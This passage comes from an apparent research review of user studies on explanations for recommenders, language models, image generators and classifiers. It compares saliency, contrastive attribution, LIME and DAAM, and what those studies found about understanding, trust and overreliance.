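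This evidence also makes it hard to separate the effects of users' traits from those of the application. Almost all the results on decision-making style come from recommendations of places to visit, so it is hard to tell whether that style would matter when someone chooses a film. Wardatzky and colleagues concluded that the studies' methods differed too much for a meta-analysis and that the data were too sparse to settle which traits matter.

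### Scores from a recommender's model

In *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Radensky, Downey and colleagues showed users terms that came from the model itself. They used Semantic Sanity, which recommends computer science papers, to compare local explanations of single recommendations with global explanations of the whole feed.

The recommender uses a linear model that gives each term a weight. To score a term in a paper, the software multiplies the weight by the term's TF-IDF value, which is high if the term is frequent in the paper and rare elsewhere. Because the model is linear, removing the term would lower the paper's score by exactly this product, so gradient times input and deletion give the same result. The local explanation showed two to four terms with high positive products. The global explanation showed the 80 terms most related to the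 feed.

The local explanations, however, were not completely faithful. Users could click on a term to change its weight, but the highest-scoring terms were often the same from paper to paper, so Radensky and colleagues added some randomness to the choice of terms. More variety gave users more terms to adjust but made the explanation of why a paper had appeared less accurate. People who also had the global explanation wanted less variety, probably because they could adjust the model there.

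In the first study, 30 researchers spent up to 15 minutes improving a feed on a topic of their choice. Half tried local and global explanations in turn, and the others had both at once. Those who had both at once were more confident that they could explain how the system should improve (p = 0.015 against global alone and p = 0.030 against local alone), but none of the results remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

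Nine of the 30 participants said they had forgotten or rarely used the local explanations, compared with one for the global explanation. Another participant saw in the global explanation that the feed favoured a particular author, and reduced that author's weight. This resembles using saliency maps to find an image model's biases, except that the user found the problem in a list of terms for the whole feed and could correct it.

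The second study tested whether participants could detect the system's errors. Radensky and colleagues gave each feed a fixed topic, such as misinformation on social media, so that a wrong recommendation would be wrong for everyone. Three annotators had to agree on which papers were relevant. Another 30 researchers then judged six recommended papers, half of them irrelevant, and rated their confidence. They also predicted the system's ranking of three new papers, including a relevant one that the system had wrongly placed near the bottom.

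Neither type of explanation, nor the combination, significantly affected how well people did. On one of the two feeds, people with both explanations took longer to spot irrelevant papers. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and a follow-up study did not support the finding.

The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The task may also have been too easy, since computer scientists can often judge a paper by its title. Similarly, highlights added little when readers could already judge the sentiment of reviews. Neither study included a no-explanation baseline.

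### Film explanations from a language model

In *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2026) tested explanations that are better described as justifications. They randomly assigned participants in the United States to see film recommendations with no explanation, a generic explanation or a contextualised one, which referred to films the participant had already seen. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the explanations. One contextualised explanation, for example, compared *Interstellar* to *Inception* and *Gladiator*. After excluding people who failed attention checks, answered too quickly or admitted answering at random, they analysed 2,740 ratings from 759 participants.

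| Average rating out of 7 | No explanation | Generic | Contextualised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and trust | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 |
| Practical usefulness | 5.32 | 5.34 | 5.44 |
| Intention to watch | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 |

Contextualised explanations raised the intention to watch by about a quarter of a point over no explanation. This increase was still significant in a regression that accounted for each person giving several ratings, but the apparent drop with generic explanations was not. In the same regression, contextualised explanations clearly improved ratings of understanding and trust but did not significantly affect perceived usefulness.

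Both kinds of explanation described the film and were of similar length, so the difference in their results probably comes from the references to the viewer's history. The experiment is therefore good evidence about persuasion. It did not measure effectiveness, in the sense of the gap above, because participants did not watch the films. They only rated how much the text helped them judge whether they would like a film, and a person can be confident in that judgment and still be disappointed by the film.

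Participants had marked which films they had seen, not which they had liked. Feng and colleagues note that the language model's explanations tended to treat viewing as preference. A participant who had seen *Gladiator* without enjoying it might therefore read that a new film would appeal to her for the same reasons *Gladiator* had.

These explanations would fail the randomisation check by design, because the prompt contained the film and, for contextualised explanations, the viewing history, but nothing about how the recommender had scored the film. If a different recommender had suggested the same film to the same person, the suggestion would have come with the same explanation. By that standard the explanations resemble placebos, although they contain information about the film. One man said in an interview that they helped him realise the recommended films weren't for him. An explanation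 that lowers uptake in this way could be very effective.

### Understanding without better choices

In her University of Amsterdam doctoral thesis, *Is explanation the cure?*, Wang (2026) tested what people learn about the recommender itself in two experiments. In the first, she used a film recommender in an eye-tracking laboratory to compare local explanations, global explanations, joint explanations that combined the two, and no explanation. She showed the explanations with or without illustrations. Users might read in a joint explanation that the system compares films with their profile and that this film is a 75% fit.

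Participants understood the system best with joint explanations, both on a test and by their own assessment. Joint explanations in plain text also modestly improved trust and attitudes towards the system, but these gains disappeared when Wang added illustrations. People who looked at the explanations for longer understood the system better but did not trust it more.

The second experiment used news recommendations and an online quota sample of Dutch people. Joint explanations again improved understanding compared with no explanation, but mainly for people who already knew more about AI, had better skills with it or viewed it more favourably. Others generally learned little. Participants in most other recommender studies are young and well educated, so those studies may overstate how much explanations would teach the general public.

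Wang's results fit Radensky and colleagues' tentative finding that local and global explanations work better together. Her measures of understanding resemble those in AI-focused tasks because they concern the recommender, not the film or article. Understanding improved in both experiments, so the direction of that effect carried over from films to news. The experiments do not show whether people who understood the recommender better chose films they enjoyed more.

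### Differences between kinds of item

People might want explanations more for decisions that take more thought, such as choosing a flat rather than lunch. Tran and colleagues tested this with 553 participants, 94% students and 71% Vietnamese. Each participant used one recommender, for restaurants (which the researchers treated as a low-involvement decision), tours (average) or long-term accommodation (high). Participants rated the recommended item and could click for an explanation of the recommendation.

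The explanations either compared the item's predicted rating with those of similar items, pointed to an earlier choice with similar features, or listed the participant's stated requirements next to the item's features.

| Share who opened the explanation | Restaurants | Tours | Accommodation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted ratings | 62% | 57% | 62% |
| Similar features | 69% | 71% | 56% |
| Stated requirements | 62% | 56% | 58% |

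The kind of item made no significant difference to how many people opened the explanation (p = 0.655). The relationship between ratings and opening the explanation was also not significant for any of the three kinds of item, though people who disliked their recommendation seemed more likely to open the explanation for accommodation and less likely to for restaurants. Of those who gave their recommended item 2 out of 5, 79% opened the explanation for accommodation and 53% for restaurants. Tran and colleagues plausibly suggest that people investigate a bad suggestion only when the decision is important.

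Opening an explanation is also weak evidence that it helps. The study did not measure whether explanations changed people's choices, and the participants were not really renting a flat. About four in ten never opened the explanation, which matters for comparisons with image experiments, where the saliency map is usually shown whether or not people want it. If researchers compare only people who open an explanation with people who don't, they may mistake a difference between the two groups for an effect of the explanation. To avoid this, they would need to compare everyone who could open one with everyone who couldn't.

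Tintarev and Masthoff's studies provide evidence that the kind of item affects which explanation works best. Non-personalised explanations were more effective than personalised ones for cameras, but a similar comparison with films found no significant difference. This may be because buyers can check a camera's features against their needs before buying it, whereas viewers can tell little about a film's quality from a list of its actors. The two studies can't establish that this is the reason.

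Feng and colleagues also compared film genres. Participants were less willing to watch recommended comedies than adventure films, but genre did not change the effect of the explanations. Differences in how much people like the items therefore don't imply differences in how explanations work.

### Testing the image and text findings on recommendations

Computational findings are the easiest to test because they don't depend on anyone's taste. Researchers can apply the randomisation check to a recommender or run a deletion test on a customer's past purchases.

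Weights on past items also share a limit of saliency maps, which show where the evidence is but not what it is. A viewer can't tell from a high weight on *Interstellar* whether the recommender responded to the director, the spaceships or the running time. Weights on attributes would be more informative, but a recommender that works only from other people's ratings doesn't use attributes, so a better explanation may not be available.

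People can also try to predict a recommender's output, as participants did when they ranked papers in Radensky and colleagues' study. The correct answer in such AI-focused tasks is what the system does, so personal taste is not an obstacle. A recommender that relied heavily on one misleading feature, such as an author's name, could be fairly compared with the classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background.

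To test whether explanations help people detect errors, researchers must define what counts as an error. They can do this by fixing the topic, but that removes the personal interest that makes a recommendation good or bad. They can instead use requirements that the person has stated. If someone asks for a flat within one kilometre of the centre for under €900 a month, researchers can recommend one that breaks either condition and see whether an explanation helps the person notice. A table of requirements beside the flat's features should make this easy, much as a picture of a faultless circuit board helped factory workers to check a highlighted defect. However, this test covers only errors of fact, so it would miss a flat that meets every condition but is still a bad recommendation.

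When recommendations are a matter of taste, researchers can measure overreliance only by using people's later judgements. In the invented film example, acceptance rose from 60% to 70% among people who would enjoy the film and from 20% to 60% among those who wouldn't. The second increase corresponds to accepting more wrong answers from a classifier. To measure it, researchers would have to persuade some people who declined the film to watch it, then find out how much they liked it. A viewer may also dislike a film even though the system made no error in the usual sense. If a recommender correctly estimates that she has a 70% chance of enjoying each film, she will dislike about three in ten.

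Radensky, Tran, Feng, Wang and their colleagues all ran their experiments in sessions they had arranged. Researchers could also run a field experiment on a live service, showing explanations to randomly chosen customers and recording what they did over the following weeks. For a shop, the most useful outcomes would be which purchases customers kept and which they returned. For a streaming service, they might be which films viewers finished and how they rated them afterwards. Clicks alone would measure only whether the explanations persuaded people. Even finishing a film is imperfect evidence of a good choice, because some people watch bad films to the end.

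## Evidence from generative systems

A chatbot makes a separate prediction for each token of its answer, based on the prompt and the answer so far. The answer therefore has no single score to explain, unlike a classifier's label or a recommender's predicted rating.

For a 200-token prompt and a 50-token answer, scoring every prompt token for every answer token gives 200 × 50 = 10,000 scores. Each answer token also depends on the answer tokens before it, which adds 0 + 1 + … + 49 = 1,225 scores. A sentiment classifier reading the same 200 tokens would need only 200 scores.

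Attribution methods mostly carry over to generative models, but the quantity they explain has to change. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) sorts attribution methods for language models into four families, which alter the input (such as occlusion), fit a simpler model (LIME), use gradients (Integrated Gradients) or pass the output back through the network (LRP). All four examples also work on classifiers.

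Researchers who alter a prompt must also decide whether to let the model write a new answer. If they delete a word and let it do so, the tokens they wanted to explain may disappear. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* therefore keeps the original answer and records the probability the model gives each token in it. Keeping the answer fixed can hide indirect influence. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris, on the Seine". Deleting "France" may greatly lower the probability of "Paris" but barely change that of "Seine", because "Paris" still comes before it in the fixed answer. But if the model had written a new answer without "France" in the prompt, it would probably not have mentioned the Seine.

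### Choosing what to explain

Few people would read 10,000 scores. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* adds a summary to its grid that lists the most influential prompt tokens and the most affected answer tokens. Other methods compute fewer scores, but each measures something different.

The simplest choice is to explain one token. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2, an early language model, continued with "barking". Methods such as gradient times input usually give the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That word rules out "bark" and "barks", but it doesn't explain why the model preferred "barking" to "crying" or "walking".

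Yin and Neubig therefore explain why the model chose one token, the target, instead of another, the foil. In the version that deletes words, the score for a word is

[q(target) − q(target without the word)] − [q(foil) − q(foil without the word)]

where q is the model's output for a token. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Word removed | Drop for "barking" | Drop for "crying" | Drop for "walking" | "Barking", not "crying" | "Barking", not "walking" |
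|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "from" | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "dog" | 2.0 | −0.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| "stop" | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

"From" supports all three verbs about equally, so the subtraction nearly removes it. "Dog" explains the choice over "crying" and "stop" explains the choice over "walking", which matches Yin and Neubig's explanations for this sentence. But the explanation depends on the foil, which the user has to supply.

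One test of contrastive explanations used sentences in which grammar determines which word is evidence for the correct choice. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" is the reason that "themselves" is right and "herself" is wrong. Contrastive explanations found such words better than random scores did in most cases, while ordinary explanations did not always beat random scores. This is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, because the model may not rely on the word a grammarian would choose.

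Users will often care more about a whole sentence or answer than about one token. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, turn the answer into a single number by averaging the log probabilities of its tokens:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) × Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, earlier answer tokens)

Here x is the original or altered prompt, and y₁ to y_ℓ are the tokens of the original answer. An attribution method can treat S like a classifier's score. If the answer is a single token, S is that token's log probability.

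Averaging scores over the tokens of an answer hides which tokens a prompt sentence affects. Suppose that deleting one sentence of the prompt lowers the log probability of a date in a 50-token answer by 5 and doesn't change the other tokens' log probabilities, while deleting another sentence lowers every token's log probability by 0.1. Both sentences have an average score of 0.1, although only the first determines a fact that the user might want to check.

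One remedy is to explain a single sentence or claim. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a method that lets the user pick part of the answer and finds the prompt sentences that influenced it most. The method estimates this influence from numerical representations of the sentences, without querying the language model again, which saves money. Its faithfulness therefore depends on how well these estimates match the actual effect of removing a sentence.

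Many commercial models return only text, so users cannot see gradients or probabilities. For such models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues alter the prompt, collect a new answer and measure how similar it is to the original. This again changes what the explanation measures, from the probability of the original answer to whether the model would write a similar one.

In deletion tests on summaries and short answers, their version of LIME ranked first or tied for first in four of five combinations of model and dataset. They also surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company about highlights for news summaries. More of them thought the highlights explained the summary well when the scores came from text similarity than when they came from the model's own probabilities, an advantage the deletion tests had not shown. The survey can't show which version is more useful, because the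 practitioners gave only their impressions and had no task to perform with the highlights.

### Predicting the next word

Yin and Neubig did test performance, in an AI-focused task. They showed ten graduate students in machine learning the start of a sentence and two possible next words, and asked which word GPT-2 had given the higher probability. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten word pairs, giving 4,000 judgements in total. GPT-2 had given the correct word the higher probability half of the time.

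| Explanation | Correct predictions | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% |
| Gradient times input, contrastive | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% |
| Deletion | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% |
| Deletion, contrastive | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% |

The contrastive versions were significantly better than the ordinary ones, but by less than two percentage points. All four kinds of explanation beat the no-explanation baseline by two to four points, and Alqaraawi and colleagues also found a gain with saliency maps on photographs. In both experiments, people were much better at predicting a model's correct outputs than its mistakes. But image maps have helped in AI-focused tasks mostly when the model was wrong, whereas contrastive gradient times input helped about equally whether the model was right or wrong.

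The students saw the explanation for the same sentence they were judging, and the highlights may have revealed part of the answer. Colin and colleagues hid their saliency maps during the test to prevent this. Yin and Neubig thought such leakage was less of a concern with highlights than with other explanations. But their experiment doesn't show that the students learned anything they could apply to a new sentence without highlights.

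### Highlights in a text the reader can see

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, tested highlights in a task where participants read a question, a passage of 125 to 175 words and an answer, then decided whether the answer was correct. One question asked what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The answer offered was "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", but the passage says his son gave him the title Khagan.

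The paper's subtitle refers to large language models, but the model was a version of BERT that answers by choosing where in the passage the answer starts and ends. This makes it more like a classifier with one class for each position in the text than like a chatbot. Attribution is also easier, because there are only two outputs to explain. Pafla and colleagues averaged the attribution scores for the start and the end, then highlighted the 15 words that scored highest.

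The researchers first asked 40 people to answer questions and either highlight the supporting words or explain their answers in writing. In the main experiment, 136 other participants each judged four correct and four incorrect answers. The researchers told every group that the answers and any explanations came from an AI, even when people had produced them. The groups with highlights and the groups with written explanations judged answers to different sets of questions, so each set had its own no-explanation baseline.

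| Question set | What participants saw besides the passage and answer | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | 79.2% |
| First | Integrated Gradients highlights | 80.8% |
| First | LRP highlights | 72.5% |
| First | Highlights made by people | 71.9% |
| First | Only the answer highlighted | 71.7% |
| Second | Nothing | 72.5% |
| Second | Explanation written by a person | 76.7% |
| Second | Explanation written by ChatGPT | 67.5% |
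| Second | Supporting sentence copied or paraphrased | 67.5% |

None of the differences within either set was statistically significant. Most groups had only 15 people, and Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small to detect modest effects. A rough calculation from 120 judgements per group puts the difference between Integrated Gradients and no explanation at about −8 to +12 points. The range would be wider if the calculation accounted for each person making eight judgements.

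The correctness of the answer mattered far more. Across all groups, people accurately judged 94.7% of the correct answers but only 52.0% of the incorrect ones, so they accepted almost half of the wrong answers. The groups without explanations showed the same pattern, so the study gives little evidence that the highlights caused this overreliance.

Participants' ratings were a poor guide to their performance. They rated Integrated Gradients highlights significantly less helpful than human highlights, by 1.2 points on a five-point scale, yet the Integrated Gradients group had the highest accuracy. That group also took longer than the group with human highlights, and Pafla and colleagues speculate that unhelpful highlights made people check the answers more carefully. Participants who trusted the AI less also performed better (r = −0.38), but half of the AI's answers were wrong, so distrust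 was more useful here than it would be with a more accurate model.

### Evidence the reader has not seen

An explanation can help people more when they don't have the source text. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) studied a system that answers factual questions by finding a Wikipedia passage and extracting a short answer from it. Some participants saw or heard the passage, or only the sentence containing the answer. Others heard a summary that the researchers had written.

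Each of the seven groups had 75 crowd workers, who accepted or rejected answers to 40 questions. Half of the answers were wrong. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 15 cents from their bonus for accepting a wrong one.

| What participants received with the answer | Spoken | On screen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.2% | Not tested |
| System's confidence | 68.1% | Not tested |
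| Confidence and written summary | 71.3% | Not tested |
| Confidence and evidence sentence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Confidence and full passage | 70.4% | 77.6% |

The clearest result is for spoken answers. Adding the evidence sentence to the confidence score raised accuracy by 7.5 points, and people accepted 34% of wrong answers instead of 40%. Hearing the full passage wasn't significantly better than hearing the confidence score alone, probably because listeners couldn't skip ahead or reread. People who read the passage on screen did significantly better than those who heard it. But the on-screen groups had no baseline of their own, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the evidence from that of using a screen.

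Bansal and colleagues found that highlights in beer and book reviews gave no benefit over a confidence score. González and colleagues suggest that evidence passages worked because they gave people new information, whereas highlights mark words that readers can already see. Pafla and colleagues' result fits this account, since all participants had the passage, including those in the baseline groups. The size of the benefit may therefore depend more on what users can see without the explanation than on whether the system generates text.

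The choice of questions probably helped too. González and colleagues removed questions that the system had answered correctly but with evidence that did not justify the answer. People using a real system would sometimes reject a correct answer because the evidence did not justify it.

Evidence also misled people. When asked how many baseball teams play in the National League, the system answered 30. In the passage, 30 was the total for the National League and the American League, with 15 in each, but many participants accepted the answer. Overlap in wording between question and evidence accounted for about a third of errors. Most of the others involved evidence that sounded plausible but did not answer the question.

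In a more recent experiment, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (*To Believe or Not To Believe*, 2026) asked people to check facts that a generative language model, GPT-OSS, had extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. One group had only the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third read an explanation written by the same model. The model's original answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones, which made up about 30% of the answers participants saw.

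People given the three paragraphs judged the answers faster than those given the full article, and about as accurately. The written explanations also saved time, but people who read them accepted more of the wrong answers. These explanations were justifications, like the film explanations written by GPT-4 Turbo. Irons and colleagues had instructed the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead.

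A search algorithm chose the paragraphs because they shared words with the answer, so it would have chosen the same ones for any model that gave that answer. This means they weren't saliency explanations either. Still, the time they saved supports Müller's idea that highlighting is most useful when people need help finding the evidence. A saliency explanation might save as much time if it pointed to the same paragraphs.

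### Uncertainty, citations and written reasoning

Chatbots can show several other displays that look like saliency explanations or serve a similar purpose. If a tenant pastes her rental agreement into a chatbot and asks how much notice she has to give, each display gives her different information about the reply.

| Display | What it shows | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency explanation | Parts of the prompt | Which clauses did the answer depend on? |
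| Uncertainty highlight | Parts of the answer | Which words did the model consider less likely? |
| Citation | A source | Where can the tenant check the answer? |
| Written reasoning | Additional text | What steps does the model write on the way to the answer? |

Citations, saliency explanations and uncertainty highlights can disagree. If the model answers "one month" because that is the period in most agreements, a citation to the right clause may support the answer even though the model hardly used that clause. A faithful saliency explanation would give the clause a low score. An uncertainty highlight would not mark the answer if the model assigned it a high probability, whether or not the answer was correct.

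Showing a system's uncertainty can also be more useful than showing an explanation. In González and colleagues' spoken conditions, the confidence score alone raised accuracy by 10.9 points, more than adding the evidence sentence did. If a study shows one group both the score and the explanation and shows another group neither, researchers can't attribute the gain to the explanation.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) connects saliency with citations by scoring the documents, sentences or words in a prompt and treating those with high scores as citations for the answer. These citations can help readers check the answer, but a high score shows only that the model used the source, which it may have misunderstood. For example, the passage about the National League could score highly even if the model wrongly answered that there are 30 teams.

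The same paper applies attribution to written reasoning. It treats the text a model writes before its final answer as part of the input, then scores how much the answer depended on each part. These scores are a saliency explanation of the answer, but the reasoning itself is not. Monteiro Paes and colleagues make a similar distinction and cite evidence that models' written explanations of their own outputs are unstable and vary in quality.

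User researchers studying chatbots have turned to these other displays. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), for example, describes a preregistered experiment on explanations, sources and inconsistencies in a language model's responses. It measures how much participants rely on the answers, how accurate participants are and whether they click on the sources. Such results could help a designer decide whether to add links, but they wouldn't show what happens when users see which parts of their prompt mattered.

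### Maps of generated pictures

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it over many steps until a picture appears. At each step, cross-attention layers compare the words of the prompt with patches of the unfinished picture and give each word-patch pair a weight between 0 and 1, which controls how much the word contributes to that patch. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) displayed the average weights for each word as a map.

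Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, developed this into an attribution method. Their method, DAAM, enlarges the grids of weights to the size of the finished picture and adds them up:

map for a word at position (x, y) = Σ weight of the word at (x, y), over all steps, layers and attention heads

An attention head is one of several sets of weights that a layer computes in parallel. For the prompt "monkey with hat walking", DAAM produces separate maps for "monkey", "hat" and "walking".

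DAAM maps look like ordinary saliency maps but work in the opposite direction, starting from a word in the input and marking regions of the output picture. To explain why the monkey has an odd shadow, one would need to start from the shadow and score the words. Comparing all the words' maps at that spot could provide these scores from the same weights. Strictly, only this version would be a saliency explanation, because it marks parts of the input.

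The usual attribution methods are hard to apply to image generators. A gradient method would need a backward pass for every pixel at every step, or about 7.9 million passes for a 512 × 512 picture generated in 30 steps. With deletion, there may be no matching region to compare before and after, since Tang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that even small alterations produced a very different picture.

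DAAM's maps were tested against outlines drawn around the objects in 200 generated pictures. The score was the area shared by the map and the outline, divided by the total area they cover. On pictures from realistic prompts, DAAM averaged 64.8% for common objects, compared with 20.4% for marking the whole picture and 82.9% for Mask R-CNN, a network trained to outline such objects. Fifty crowd workers also rated how well each map reflected the word it was made for. Maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives scored close to "good", while those for numerals and adverbs scored closer to "fair".

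Both tests measure whether a map looks right, not whether the word influenced the marked region. In Tang and colleagues' results, maps for descriptive adjectives spread far beyond the objects the adjectives described. But when the researchers kept the layout fixed and changed only the adjective, the whole picture changed. A rater might therefore mark down a map for covering background that the adjective had affected.

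*BiasMap* (2025) uses a related method that can draw a map for a concept that was never in the prompt, such as "woman" for a picture generated from "a photo of a doctor". The map may help researchers study social bias, but a word that wasn't in the prompt can't have influenced the picture. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses DAAM to follow how the maps change from step to step. It likewise treats attention as a useful signal for attribution but not as a true outline of an object.

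It is unclear whether anyone has run a controlled experiment on how these maps affect users. Tang and colleagues' raters judged the maps but did not use them to complete a task. One of the paper's findings could be turned into such a task. The prompt "a giraffe and a zebra" tended to produce only one of the animals, and the maps for the two words overlapped more when this happened. Researchers could ask people to fix the prompt with real maps, random maps or no maps, and count how many attempts they need. An overlap might help people diagnose the problem, but it wouldn't show them how to reword the prompt.

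### Classifier findings that still need a test

Neither Yin and Neubig nor Monteiro Paes and colleagues used the randomisation check. A language model with random weights would write gibberish, so researchers could not compare its answers with the original ones. They could avoid this problem by keeping the original answer fixed and recomputing the scores as they randomise each layer. If they used Integrated Gradients and added up the scores for each token, positive and negative values might cancel, as they did in BERT.

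The experiments above also lack a group shown random highlights. In the closest equivalent, Pafla and colleagues highlighted the AI's answer in the passage, but this was useful for finding the answer. People rated these highlights more helpful than those from either attribution method, so a machine-made explanation may need to be more helpful than a simple search for the answer before it is worth showing.

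These studies also don't test the most consistent benefit of saliency maps on images, which is helping people notice that a model relies on a misleading feature. A comparable flaw in a chatbot might be medical advice that changes with the patient's name. If the name strongly affects one recommendation, an explanation of that sentence should highlight the name, but an average over a long answer might hide its effect. Researchers could build such a flaw into a model and test whether people find it more often with highlights than by changing the name and rerunning the prompt.

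## Studies and reviews that compare domains directly

In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) studied which explanations people prefer for classifiers of images, text, sound and heart recordings. They showed 455 crowd workers pairs of explanations and asked which one in each pair was better. Asking the same question about each type of data removes at least one reason for the answers to differ.

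### Preferences across four types of data

All four classifiers were convolutional networks. One named the object in a small photograph, one judged whether a tweet was positive or negative, one recognised a spoken word, and one sorted heartbeats into five types. Five of the six explanation methods marked parts of the input: LIME, plain gradients, Grad-CAM++ (a version of Grad-CAM with more compact highlights), SHAP (which uses game theory to divide the model's output among the parts of the input) and Anchor (which looks for a rule, such as the presence of one word, that nearly guarantees the model's answer). The sixth, explanation by example, showed the training cases that produced network activity most similar to the input's.

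The table gives the share of comparisons each method won. The 95% margins of error range from 2.5 to 5.3 percentage points. A dash means the researchers did not use the method on that type of data.

| Method | Images | Text | Sound | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training examples | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% | – | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% | – | – |
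| Plain gradients | 39.4% | – | 46.1% | 40.4% |
| Anchor | 38.9% | 25.8% | – | – |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |

Four saliency methods ranked in the same order on images, sound and heartbeats, although Grad-CAM++ and plain gradients were too close to separate on sound and heartbeats. The way the explanations were displayed may partly account for this agreement. Participants could hear the sounds, but the explanations for both sounds and heartbeats highlighted sections of a graph, much as a saliency map highlights regions of a picture.

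On text, LIME came first, SHAP rose from last place to second, and the examples fell to third. Jeyakumar and colleagues noticed that the training tweets most similar to a given tweet could seem unrelated to it, whereas similar photographs commonly showed the same kind of object in a similar position. LIME's display was also more informative for text, where it labelled the sentiment of words and gave the expected probabilities. On images, LIME depended on an algorithm that sometimes did a bad job of dividing the picture into patches.

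The shares in different columns aren't comparable, because each depends on which other methods were included. On images, LIME was compared with the examples, which won almost all their comparisons. If LIME won a tenth of its comparisons with the examples, it must have won about 57% of those with the other four methods. The rise from 47.7% to 70.4% therefore exaggerates how much better people liked LIME on text than on images.

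People's preference for an explanation is also a doubtful guide to how useful it is. Jeyakumar and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises an aeroplane by the sky around it. A faithful map highlights the sky, which is what someone checking the network for biases needs to see, but people may prefer a map that highlights the aeroplane.

### Predicting a model's answers from text and tables

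Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead measured performance on the same AI-focused task with two types of data. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course. One classifier classified the sentiment of single sentences from film reviews, and the other used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

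In one test, participants studied 16 cases with the model's answers and predicted its answers for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In the other test, they saw a case with the model's answer and predicted its answer for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. The model was wrong on about half of the original cases, so knowing the right answer did not help participants predict the model's.

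Hase and Bansal tested two methods besides LIME and Anchor. The prototype method shows the stored example most similar to the input, and the decision-boundary method shows a series of small edits that would change the model's answer. Some participants saw explanations from all four methods together. The table gives the change in accuracy after explanations, in percentage points, with 95% margins.

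| Explanation | Text | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| All four combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME on tables produced a statistically significant gain. Hase and Bansal suggest that a method can succeed in one domain and fail in another, but warn that their intervals are wide. LIME's gain on tables was about 10 points larger than its gain on text, but a rough calculation from the two margins puts the true difference anywhere from −3 to +23, so even this difference may be due to chance. The order of the five explanations is almost reversed between the columns (a rank correlation of −0.9), but nearly every pair of figures within a column is too close to rank.

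If the LIME difference is real, it may be because every row of a table has the same fields. A participant who learns how education affected one prediction can apply this to the next person, whereas a new sentence mostly contains words that no earlier explanation covered. The difference would then depend on how much the inputs have in common, and a set of X-rays taken from the same angle would resemble a table more than a set of holiday photographs would.

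LIME also gave poor explanations for some sentences. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and LIME gave five of its words tiny weights, below 0.04. Three of those words were different in the altered version, which the model rated as negative. A reader relying on the weights would have expected the rating to stay positive.

The experiment had no group that repeated the rounds without explanations. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but some of it could come from practice, because participants had seen the same material twice.

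On both text and tabular data, participants' ratings of how well each explanation showed the model's reasons did not detectably predict whether they then answered correctly. An increase in rating from 4 to 5, out of 7, was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on text and between −2.6 and +5.3 on tables. This makes the crowd workers' preferences for LIME or for similar examples weaker evidence that those explanations are useful.

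Neither of these classifiers handled images. Colin and colleagues' experiment with images of huskies, leaves and foxes used a similar design, but the two experiments shared no attribution method, so comparing them can't show how any single method performs on both photographs and text.

### Text and image experiments from one research group

Felix Biessmann and his co-authors ran separate experiments on text and images with the same idea behind them, that a good explanation lets people answer quickly and accurately. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, applied it to text. Crowd workers sorted books into nine categories by their descriptions, or judged the sentiment of film reviews. Some saw explanations from LIME or from a simpler method based on how strongly each word varies with the model's predictions. The measure was an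 information transfer rate:

rate = I(person's answers; model's answers) / average time per answer

Here I is the mutual information, the amount of information, in bits, that the two sets of answers share. In an invented case with two equally common labels, people agree with the model 80% of the time and take ten seconds per review. The mutual information is 0.28 bits, so the rate is 0.028 bits per second. If explanations raise agreement to 90% and cut the time to eight seconds, the mutual information rises to 0.53 bits and the rate to 0.53 / 8, or 0.066 bits per second.

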